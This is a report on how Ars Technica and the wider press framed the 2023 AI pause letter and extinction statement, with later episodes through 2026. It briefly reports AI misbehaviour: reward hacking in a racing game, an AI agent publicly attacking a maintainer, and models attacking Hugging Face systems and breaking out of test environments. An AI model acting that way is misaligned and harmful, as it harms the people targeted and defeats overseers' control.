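# Ars Technica and the AI extinction warnings of 2023

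## The two warnings of 2023 and the site that reported them

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits published short texts within ten weeks of each other, warning that artificial intelligence might endanger humanity as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), best known as the pause letter, is an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, best known as the extinction statement, followed on 30 May and is a single sentence naming extinction as a risk of AI. Ars Technica, an American technology news site with a technically minded readership, covered the extinction statement the day it was released. This report examines how the site framed such warnings, how far it reported and doubted them, and how its readers responded.

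Ars Technica's own articles and the comment threads beneath them were not consulted for this report, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. What an article contained, or what readers wrote under it, is included only where an independent source describes it; otherwise the question is left open. The warnings themselves are better documented. Both texts are public, as are their sponsors' explanations, a good deal of press comment and a small survey of people who signed.

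An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe. Framing is the choice of what a news story puts first, whom it quotes and which doubts it includes. The pause letter contains several quite different warnings, only some of them existential, so any reporter who covered it had to decide which one to focus on.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. In *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, Hendrix (2023) described it as a nonprofit that Elon Musk funded and advised. Its letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-4. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce new text. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open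 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, and so could the use of systems already on the market. But as Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter does not explain how anyone would verify a pause. It also does not define "more powerful". In its FAQs, the institute proposed measuring power by the total computation used in a training run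 and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not specify.

Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance, so that any system built under the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. Much of that is ordinary technology policy, and none of it depends on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

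The letter's stated reasons are more mixed than its reputation suggests. Its premise is that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. Of the four rhetorical questions that follow, two concern familiar social harms, namely floods of propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two concern nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. Both are existential in the sense defined above, or close to it. Yet the word "extinction" appears nowhere in the letter, and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works cited in its notes.

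The letter gives little explanation of why anyone should expect a loss of control. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a class paper by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sets out the reasoning. Developers can see what goes into a large model and what comes out, but they understand little of what happens in between, so they cannot easily be sure that it is pursuing what they wanted and not merely what they specified. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), described the difficulty to the students: "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for". For example, a program told to maximise its score in a racing game may drive in circles collecting coins, making no progress along the course. The existential worry is that a far more capable system, with influence outside any game, might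 fail in the same way and people might then be unable to regain control of it.

The whole argument also depended on the institute's assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come sooner than many had expected. The institute conceded in the FAQs that it might be wrong about this.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 29 March. Besides Bengio and Russell, Hendrix listed Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Some of the early signatures were false. Someone had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, and pranksters or people with worse motives added names without permission, including those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates. The institute removed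 those names, but on 29 March Hendrix still found the film character John Wick on the list. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the total above 30,000, and the institute's page has since shown 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec gave a figure of more than 50,000 without explaining it, so the institute's count is safer because it keeps the list.

Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 e-mails, mostly to the letter's earliest signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A few shared the letter's existential concern, but many were much more worried about existing problems such as misinformation, fraud and careless engineering. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway because he saw the letter as the first public statement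 from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to give cautious companies some cover or push regulators to act. The sample is tiny and includes only people willing to answer, so it can't show how common each view was among the thirty thousand signatories, but it does show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean believing extinction was coming.

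The organisers' hopes were modest too, at least in retrospect. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown without being taken for "Luddite scaremongers". He was speaking in September, after no pause had come, and hindsight may have changed how he described his motives. But the FAQs, first published on 31 March, already presented the pause as a way to build political will for measures that would take longer than six months. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on the institute's behalf that AI companies had, if anything, sped up.

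### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in San Francisco in 2022, issued a much shorter warning. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter, and the resulting statement is 22 words long. It states that the world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

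DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the preamble is more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to open up discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that each worried expert would know the others were worried too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed the hope of moving the subject into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public and still be thought respectable. Tegmark later claimed nearly the same aim for the pause letter.

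HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* counted more than 350 initial signatories. They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. Hinton had recently left Google. Other signatories included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and people from well outside the field, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The center confirmed signatures by e-mail or personal contact, whereas the Future of Life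 Institute's checks had failed in the first days of its own letter.

The one-sentence statement omits nearly everything a sceptic would ask about: how AI might kill everyone, how likely that is, when it might happen, and what kind of system would do it. It also assigns no task to any company or government. The omissions were deliberate. Hendrycks told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that the core message of a longer statement can get lost and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the sentence would inspire others to think about policy. He was more concrete in an e-mail that Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, listing several pathways to harm, beginning with the use of AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics.

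The press release also makes a stronger claim than the sentence it announced. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger. The signatories had endorsed only the claim that the danger should be among the world's priorities, which a person can believe even if he thinks extinction quite improbable. In the body of the release, however, Hendrycks spoke of malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to deal with at the same time. A reporter who worked from the headline could have written a rather different story from one who read to the end, and both stories would have been accurate to the release.

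### A demand and a ranking

The two texts differ most in what they require of a signatory who runs a laboratory. The pause letter makes a time-limited demand of named parties, backed by a threat of government action. Many of the people the students interviewed signed it without fearing extinction. The extinction statement only ranks a risk, so a laboratory head could sign it and continue training larger models.

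The lists of signatories fit this difference. Bengio, Russell, Barto and Mostaque signed both texts. Musk and Wozniak, the letter's most famous signatories, were not on the statement at its release, and the chiefs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the statement. Altman, whose signature on the letter had been forged, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked drily that the statement's 22 words hardly contain more nuance, though they do drop the call for a pause.

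He argued that the brevity suited the laboratory chiefs because the sentence emphasized the power of their technology without restricting what they could do later. In March, the Future of Life Institute had been more charitable, saying it believed the laboratories would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going. On that view, a chief executive might sincerely fear the technology, sign the statement, and still refuse to stop alone. The same people would have signed under either explanation, so the lists of signatories cannot be used to tell which is right.

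Both texts met immediate objections, mainly from researchers who argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The sponsors answered mostly outside the texts. The institute mentioned bias and discrimination in its FAQs and newsletter, and the center addressed present dangers in its preamble and press release, but neither the letter nor the one-sentence statement included these points. How much of this material a news story included again depended on the story's framing.

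### Ars Technica

Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded Ars Technica in 1998 to cover computer hardware and software for enthusiasts. It has since expanded into science, technology policy and politics, and many of its regular writers hold postgraduate degrees. In May 2008 the magazine publisher Condé Nast bought the site and placed it in the same division as *Wired*. About three years later Fisher, still the editor, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the two publications did not collaborate editorially but occasionally cross-posted each other's articles. An article on Ars Technica may therefore be by an outside writer, which slightly complicates judging the site's outlook. Condé Nast's content partnership with OpenAI began in August 2024, more than a year after both warnings, so it did not affect the site's original coverage of them.

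Accounts of the readership agree, but they are old. At the time of the sale, ClickZ's *Condé Nast Expands Wired Digital via Acquisitions* described a largely male, tech-savvy audience of about 1.5 million visitors a month by an outside measure, or 4.5 million by the site's internal data. The Columbia Journalism Review described an audience of scientists, IT specialists and technologists. Adweek's *Condé Nast Primes Ars Technica for Its Big Moment* put the monthly audience at nearly 8 million and called the readers affluent, educated and "hard-core techies". These accounts come from the trade press, and some of the detail comes from an owner and an editor with advertising to sell. They make it likely that the people who read about the pause letter on Ars Technica knew more about computing than the general public did, but they don't show what those readers thought about extinction.

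Readers can respond in comment threads and in a free discussion forum called OpenForum. Advertising funds most of the site, which has also sold subscriptions since 2001. Benj Edwards wrote the site's story about the extinction statement. He was Ars Technica's senior AI reporter until the site dismissed him in March 2026.

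## How the press framed the warnings, and what can be said of Ars

The extinction statement was a single sentence with a long list of famous signatories. Reporters could open with the danger or with the people announcing it. They could quote researchers who thought the subject a distraction, or leave them out, and could ask whether companies that sell AI had something to gain by calling it dangerous. Reporters had faced much the same choices with the pause letter two months earlier, and its critics were easy to find because the letter cited some of them.

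### The present-harms objection

The research cited in the pause letter included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title likens a large language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The four issued a formal response on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic material, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they complained, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

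The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, published the response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and traces them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It urges regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

The response combines an argument about attention with an argument about responsibility. If the public and legislators spend their limited time on hypothetical machines, they have less for the people existing systems already hurt. And stories about what a digital mind might do tend to leave out the company that built and sold the system. The argument about responsibility is harder to answer because it would hold even if attention were unlimited.

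Other critics concerned with present harms mostly argued that the warnings diverted attention from them. Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. Sarah Myers West, managing director of a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, complained in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the letter distracted from regulation and enforcement needed immediately. She also thought it overlooked the possibility that Google and Microsoft would dominate the market and overstate what their products could do. In August, Bender and Alex Hanna made the same objection to the extinction statement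 in Scientific American. They cited existing harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by the software that manages workers.

The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that it also found these harms "deeply concerning", and that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. It offered examples from existing systems to readers who thought artificial general intelligence was hype. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a model meant to design drugs could design biochemical weapons instead.

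That refutes the idea that nobody can worry about both kinds of danger. It does less to answer the argument about attention, since a news story has only one opening and a legislature has limited time, and it barely addresses the argument about responsibility. The institute was also speaking only for itself. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried mainly about existing problems, so the objection applies more to the letter's text than to the people who signed it.

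A reporter who set two hostile camps against each other would have missed people who sympathised with the present-harms critics but saw no need to choose between present and future risks. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called the critics' concerns urgent and well documented in a New York Times essay, which Schneier reposted in October 2023 as Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*. They accused the "doomsayers" of making a misguided bet with everyone's future, but thought civilisation was big enough to work on more than one problem at a time. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, had signed a statement against AI harms, as had Gebru. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson cited the view of a policy group she belonged to, that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention".

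### The headlines of 30 May

A news index lists Ars Technica's story on the extinction statement under a headline that attributes the warning to OpenAI executives. Other outlets' headlines also mentioned who was giving the warning. The New York Times ran *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), and the Los Angeles Times ran the similar *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Fortune's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) put OpenAI's chief executive first, and DW's headline credited "top AI executives".

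The Ars headline was narrower than most of these. It named only one company, although the warning had more than 350 signatories, and so left out Hinton and Bengio, who did not run AI companies. Readers could have found the warning more alarming because the makers of ChatGPT presumably knew what they were talking about, or less credible because they had a product to sell.

A few headlines did take a side. Bova's called the sentence "terrifying", and Popular Science's, which began *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, suggested that the warning "might be more of the same hype". The magazine had been just as wary of the pause letter. The issue in its article *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* was that several of the letter's backers subscribed to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future. Reporters who ask who is behind a warning may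 therefore end up examining ideology as well as money.

The headlines in the two big newspapers are a poor guide to the balance of the articles beneath them. Roose gave one paragraph to unnamed sceptics, who thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. In the next paragraph he set out the opposing view that AI was improving fast. He remarked that it was odd for executives to warn against a technology they were "furiously racing to build", and noted that researchers sometimes failed to explain how disaster would come about, but he did not ask whether the warning might be good for business.

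The Los Angeles Times did question the motives behind the campaign, though only towards the end of its story. It reported that Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, suspected the campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation and complained that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. The center did not immediately respond to the paper's question about its funders. The paper also noted that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then helped to shape it, and quoted its own columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. The story's web address includes the words "is it a marketing ploy", so an editor may have considered putting the doubt in the headline.

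Neither newspaper named a critic focused on AI's present harms in its story. Popular Science ran a sceptical headline but repeated Hendrycks's explanation that the statement was a "coming out" for industry figures who had kept their fears private. The Ars headline could have fit an article like any of these, or one that quoted Gebru at length. Editors often write headlines, so this one may not reflect the reporter's choices.

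The suspicion about motive is plausible for a chief executive. Schneier on Security argues that regulation that is expensive to comply with would protect large companies from start-ups. The suspicion is much less plausible for academics with nothing to sell, and a profitable warning may still be correct. Critics of the Future of Life Institute made much of Musk's money. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer. But the institute also received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars that year, so most of the money came from elsewhere.

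### Benj Edwards on science fiction

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies technology coverage, thinks journalists should mention that larger donation, among other facts, more often. For a project on the media and AI, she asked prominent AI reporters, including Edwards, why the panic over AI had been so much more extreme than earlier alarm about social media.

Edwards blamed popular culture for fears about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which Weiss-Blatt drew from a forthcoming book, he called AI "particularly prone to this hysteria of danger" because everyone had grown up on science fiction about machines seizing power. He said those stories had "primed and conditioned" people to expect the same in real life. He also said that people had been telling stories about artificial life for 5,000 years, and that the idea of becoming gods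 by creating a new life form was a powerful metaphor.

The word "hysteria" suggests that Edwards considered at least some of the fear excessive. But he was explaining why people readily believe in an AI takeover, and someone whom films have primed to expect a disaster can still be right to expect it. Edwards gave no estimate of the danger in the remarks Weiss-Blatt printed, and her question presupposed a panic. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, thought AI provoked extreme sentiment because its implications really were more extreme, rather than because of culture, and that the long-term worries grew out of "real short-term worries".

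The remark is limited evidence about Ars Technica. Edwards was the site's senior AI reporter and had covered one of the two warnings himself. But Weiss-Blatt gives no date for the interview, and her article cites a newsletter from January 2025, so Edwards may have been recalling the spring of 2023 some time later. A reporter also doesn't decide alone what a publication runs, and some of what Ars Technica publishes comes from *Wired*. Edwards may also have kept his opinion out of his copy. A reporter who thinks the public is too ready to believe in killer robots might quote more sceptics, or might report what the signatories said and leave readers to judge.

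Weiss-Blatt called her interviewees "wonderful" and counted them among the journalists who already write about the powerful people behind the warnings, so she did not present him as part of the problem. In the same article she quoted the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes that great technology reporting tends to appear in specialist publications for "tech-savvy audiences". Lee did not name Ars Technica, though its readership fits that description.

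### Panic or publicity

Weiss-Blatt complains that the press in general spread panic. Her examples include a TIME cover of June 2023 that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and a Guardian writer's report that his article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best. She blames commercial incentives and missing context. She argues that reporters quoted predictions of catastrophe without explaining effective altruism, a movement to direct charity where it does most good, or the closely related rationalist movement, although donors from these circles had financed hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt is a committed opponent of the people she calls doomers, and most of her evidence in the article is striking cases. These show that frightening stories existed and drew many readers, but not how much of the coverage they made up.

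Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, made almost the opposite complaint in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He acknowledged Weiss-Blatt's work but argued that coverage as a whole was industry-led and generally positive. His institute's 2018 study of the British press had found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as universities. A later review of 30 studies also found mostly positive evaluations of AI. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, however, and Nielsen conceded that early work on British headlines about generative AI came closer to what Weiss-Blatt described.

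Her complaint is mainly about tone and his is mainly about sources, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. Both could have objected to a story that simply repeated the extinction statement, or to a headline that named only OpenAI's executives, because either would have been frightening and led by industry. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, from the same spring, Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, likewise observed that coverage tended to follow what companies said their technology would do. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, thought the breathless tone came from shrinking newsrooms that needed web traffic.

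João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a third view after examining the New York Times and leading newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found less hype than critics had assumed. All three papers often compared AI with nuclear weapons, but they also often covered struggles among companies, governments and citizens. Magalhães was troubled that reporters presented AI as inevitable, which he thought served the big technology companies whether the coverage was hopeful or grim.

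### Measuring the coverage

Larger studies can test some of this. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the "semantic frames" in each sentence about AI. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word brings to mind. For example, "warn" implies a speaker and something to be warned about. Semantic framing is therefore narrower than framing in the journalistic sense.

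The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may be due to the average article mentioning AI more often after the launch (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which left more sentences where a danger could appear. But danger-related frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the warning frame's share tripled.

Two annotators then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other found 31% and 67.5%. So Weiss-Blatt was right that the press grew more alarmed. But much of the new alarm concerned fraud and other specific abuses, which critics focused on present harms also wanted covered. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the later sentences, and only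 some of these may have been about extinction. The data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, and Ars Technica was not among the 18 sites studied.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, looked more directly at which dangers the press reported. They gathered English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news sites in 27 countries, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and classify the negative effects of AI in each. They found such effects in 16,312 articles. Of the North American articles in this set, 6.7% included existential risks and 50.9% included societal risks such as job losses and election misinformation. Worldwide, the figures were 7.24% and 50.6%. An article could count in several categories.

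GPT-4o's classifications were rough. When Allaham and colleagues checked them against 1,060 summaries that people had coded, 14.6% were plainly wrong. Errors on that scale could noticeably shift a figure as small as 6.7%, but they would have to be far larger to close the gap with societal risks. A more serious limitation for the warnings of 2023 is that the study averages over 34 months, so extinction might have filled the news for a week in March and another in May and still ended up with a small share.

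These numbers somewhat weaken the argument about attention. Existential risk did not crowd out other harms, at least in the general press, though nobody can say how much more coverage those harms would have received without the two warnings. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who co-wrote the study, had himself complained to the Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 about "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". A fairly small number of vivid stories may be enough to cause this.

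Technology sites could differ from national newspapers in their coverage. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examines 22,230 articles that ten technology outlets published between 2006 and July 2024. A language model trained on tweets scored how positive, neutral or negative each article was. The coverage was more positive than negative overall, and in April 2023, the month after the pause letter, the average article was mostly positive. Both positive and negative sentiment increased after 2022. The most frequent topic after ChatGPT's launch was business and investment, as one would expect from Nielsen's account. But sentiment scores reveal little about framing, because a cheerful report of a start-up's fundraising counts as positive and a sober account of an extinction warning might well count as neutral.

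The researchers considered 50 technology sites and rejected 40, including Ars Technica. To qualify, a site needed at least 500,000 followers and a dedicated AI page from which their software could collect all its AI articles. They do not say which requirement Ars Technica failed. Its sister publication *Wired* qualified, but the ten chosen outlets vary too much for their average to show how Ars Technica covered AI. Gizmodo's articles were more negative than positive, while those of TechCrunch and Hackaday were strongly positive.

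## Readers, trust and the return of extinction warnings, 2024 to 2026

No independent study of the comments under Ars Technica's 2023 stories about the two warnings has turned up. The closest substitute is about another publication's readers in 2026.

### Comments at the New York Times

In August 2026 a member of an online forum used Claude Fable, an Anthropic AI model, to sort readers' comments on Nate Soares's guest essay in the New York Times. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarises his view of superintelligent AI. The analysis covered only the 199 comments with at least two upvotes, which had 4,372 upvotes in total, and the model assigned each comment to a single theme.

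Sixteen comments objected that AI is not an "agent" because it understands nothing, wants nothing and was configured by people. Another eight treated the alarm as marketing. Together, these two groups made up about 12% of the comments and received 8% of the upvotes. Readers gave far more upvotes to the eight comments predicting that greed would keep the race going despite any warnings (547) and to the 12 that backed a pause, a slowdown or enforceable limits (456). Only four comments, with 13 upvotes, called the threat overblown.

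Distrust of AI companies was also common among readers who were alarmed about AI. Fourteen comments, with 284 upvotes, described AI as a project of oligarchs who profit at everyone else's expense. A reader can believe both that the companies are greedy and that their product might kill people, and one belief may even support the other.

The percentages are rough. The themes came from the model, and a comment that called the danger real but the timing suspicious could count under only one of them. Language models also make mistakes in this kind of work, as Allaham and colleagues found when they checked GPT-4o's summaries of news articles. With only 24 comments in the two sceptical themes, a few errors would change the result noticeably.

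One person who replied to the analysis was surprised that the sceptical themes were so small. They had assumed both views were the most common, having seen them constantly on YouTube, Reddit and Hacker News and heard them from colleagues, but conceded that some unseen filter might be responsible. Another suggested that people in technology tend to distrust what AI companies announce because they often favour open-source software and pride themselves on scepticism. Both replies were impressions, not based on any count.

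This evidence doesn't show that Ars Technica's technically minded readers scoffed at the warnings in 2023. The Times's readers, whom the analysis describes as left-leaning, were responding to an advocate's essay, not a news report. They were also writing soon after OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, whereas readers in the spring of 2023 had no such incident to consider. The remarks about technology forums also date from 2026 and do not mention Ars Technica. Technical knowledge doesn't necessarily make people dismissive, either. Someone who knows how little developers understand of what happens inside a large model might find the pause letter more convincing than a layman would.

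### A licensing deal and a retraction

The evidence is better on why readers might have come to trust the site's AI coverage less after 2023. On 20 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it would display material from Condé Nast, Ars Technica's owner, in ChatGPT and in a prototype search engine. The announcement listed eight titles, including *Wired* and the *New Yorker* but not Ars Technica, followed by "and more". The agreement also lets OpenAI train its models on Condé Nast's content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast, OpenAI Strike Multiyear Partnership in New AI Deal* (2024).

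Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, told staff in a memo (Condé Nast, 2024) that the deal with OpenAI would begin to make up for revenue lost to technology companies. He praised OpenAI as transparent. The next day, The NewsGuild of New York (2024), which represents some of his employees, complained of "a vague email on such an important issue" and demanded a meeting with management.

The deal gave Ars Technica's owner a financial tie to a company that the site often covers and whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Readers can reasonably bear that in mind, but no public description of the deal gives OpenAI any say over what reporters write.

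The fabricated quotations of February 2026 were a more direct blow. On 13 February, Ars Technica published an article by Edwards and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular plotting library for the programming language Python. The article contained quotations, attributed to Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, a program that can act online with some independence, and the account then published an attack on him by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautioned that a human might have been posing as the agent.

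According to OSNews, Shambaugh pointed this out himself in a comment under the article. Ars Technica then removed the article. 404 Media dated the removal to the same Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dated it to two days later, on Sunday, when the editor, Ken Fisher, published an apology. Ars Technica may have taken the page down on Friday and explained why on Sunday.

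Edwards took full responsibility. He wrote that he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried using an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool failed because the post mentioned harassment, which broke its content rules. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and did not check it against the original. He said that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves and that Orland had no part in the error. Fisher called the fabrication a "serious failure of our standards" but said, after a review of recent work, that it appeared to be isolated.

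Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that many readers expressed frustration and disappointment in a long comment thread. Aurich Lawson, the site's creative director, closed the thread on 27 February and promised to publish a guide to how the site uses AI. By the next day, Edwards's author page described his job in the past tense, so he may have left just before the first reports of his dismissal appeared in March. OSNews partly blamed the site's rules. They barred the publication of unlabelled AI material but, in its view, left reporters free to use AI for research, where an invented quotation can enter a story unnoticed.

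The thread is the best-documented response by Ars Technica's readers to the site's AI coverage, but it was about invented quotations and does not show what they thought about extinction. The episode also does not show a fault in the 2023 stories, and none of these accounts reports an error in them. Someone who lost confidence in Edwards in 2026 might reread his earlier work more suspiciously, but that suspicion would not be evidence of an error.

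### The superintelligence statement of 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that was shorter than the pause letter but made a much larger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human minds, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 1,000 people had signed at first, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000 and presented the statement as a successor to its own extinction statement.

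The new statement was the first of the three to both use the word "extinction" and make a demand. The pause letter had not used the word, and the extinction statement had demanded nothing. The new statement listed extinction alongside economic upheaval, loss of control and threats to civil liberties. Stuart Russell, who signed again, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, though the word "prohibition" suggests something stronger.

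Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak also signed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) and The Decoder between them also listed Prince Harry; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The suspicion that extinction warnings are a form of advertising is hard to apply to these people. Most had no AI model to sell, and they were asking governments to outlaw the product that the leading laboratories were racing to build. A similar charge that Yann LeCun had recently made against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fits better. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor of Anthropic, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of the dangers of advanced AI while building it.

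### The warnings from Anthropic's staff

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. He thought the laboratories' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, because researchers who see the hazard carry on for fear that a competitor will get there first. The Future of Life Institute had said much the same about competitive pressure in 2023, but as an outsider giving the laboratories the benefit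 of the doubt.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Marks also pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems. The signatories of 2023 had no comparable incidents to cite.

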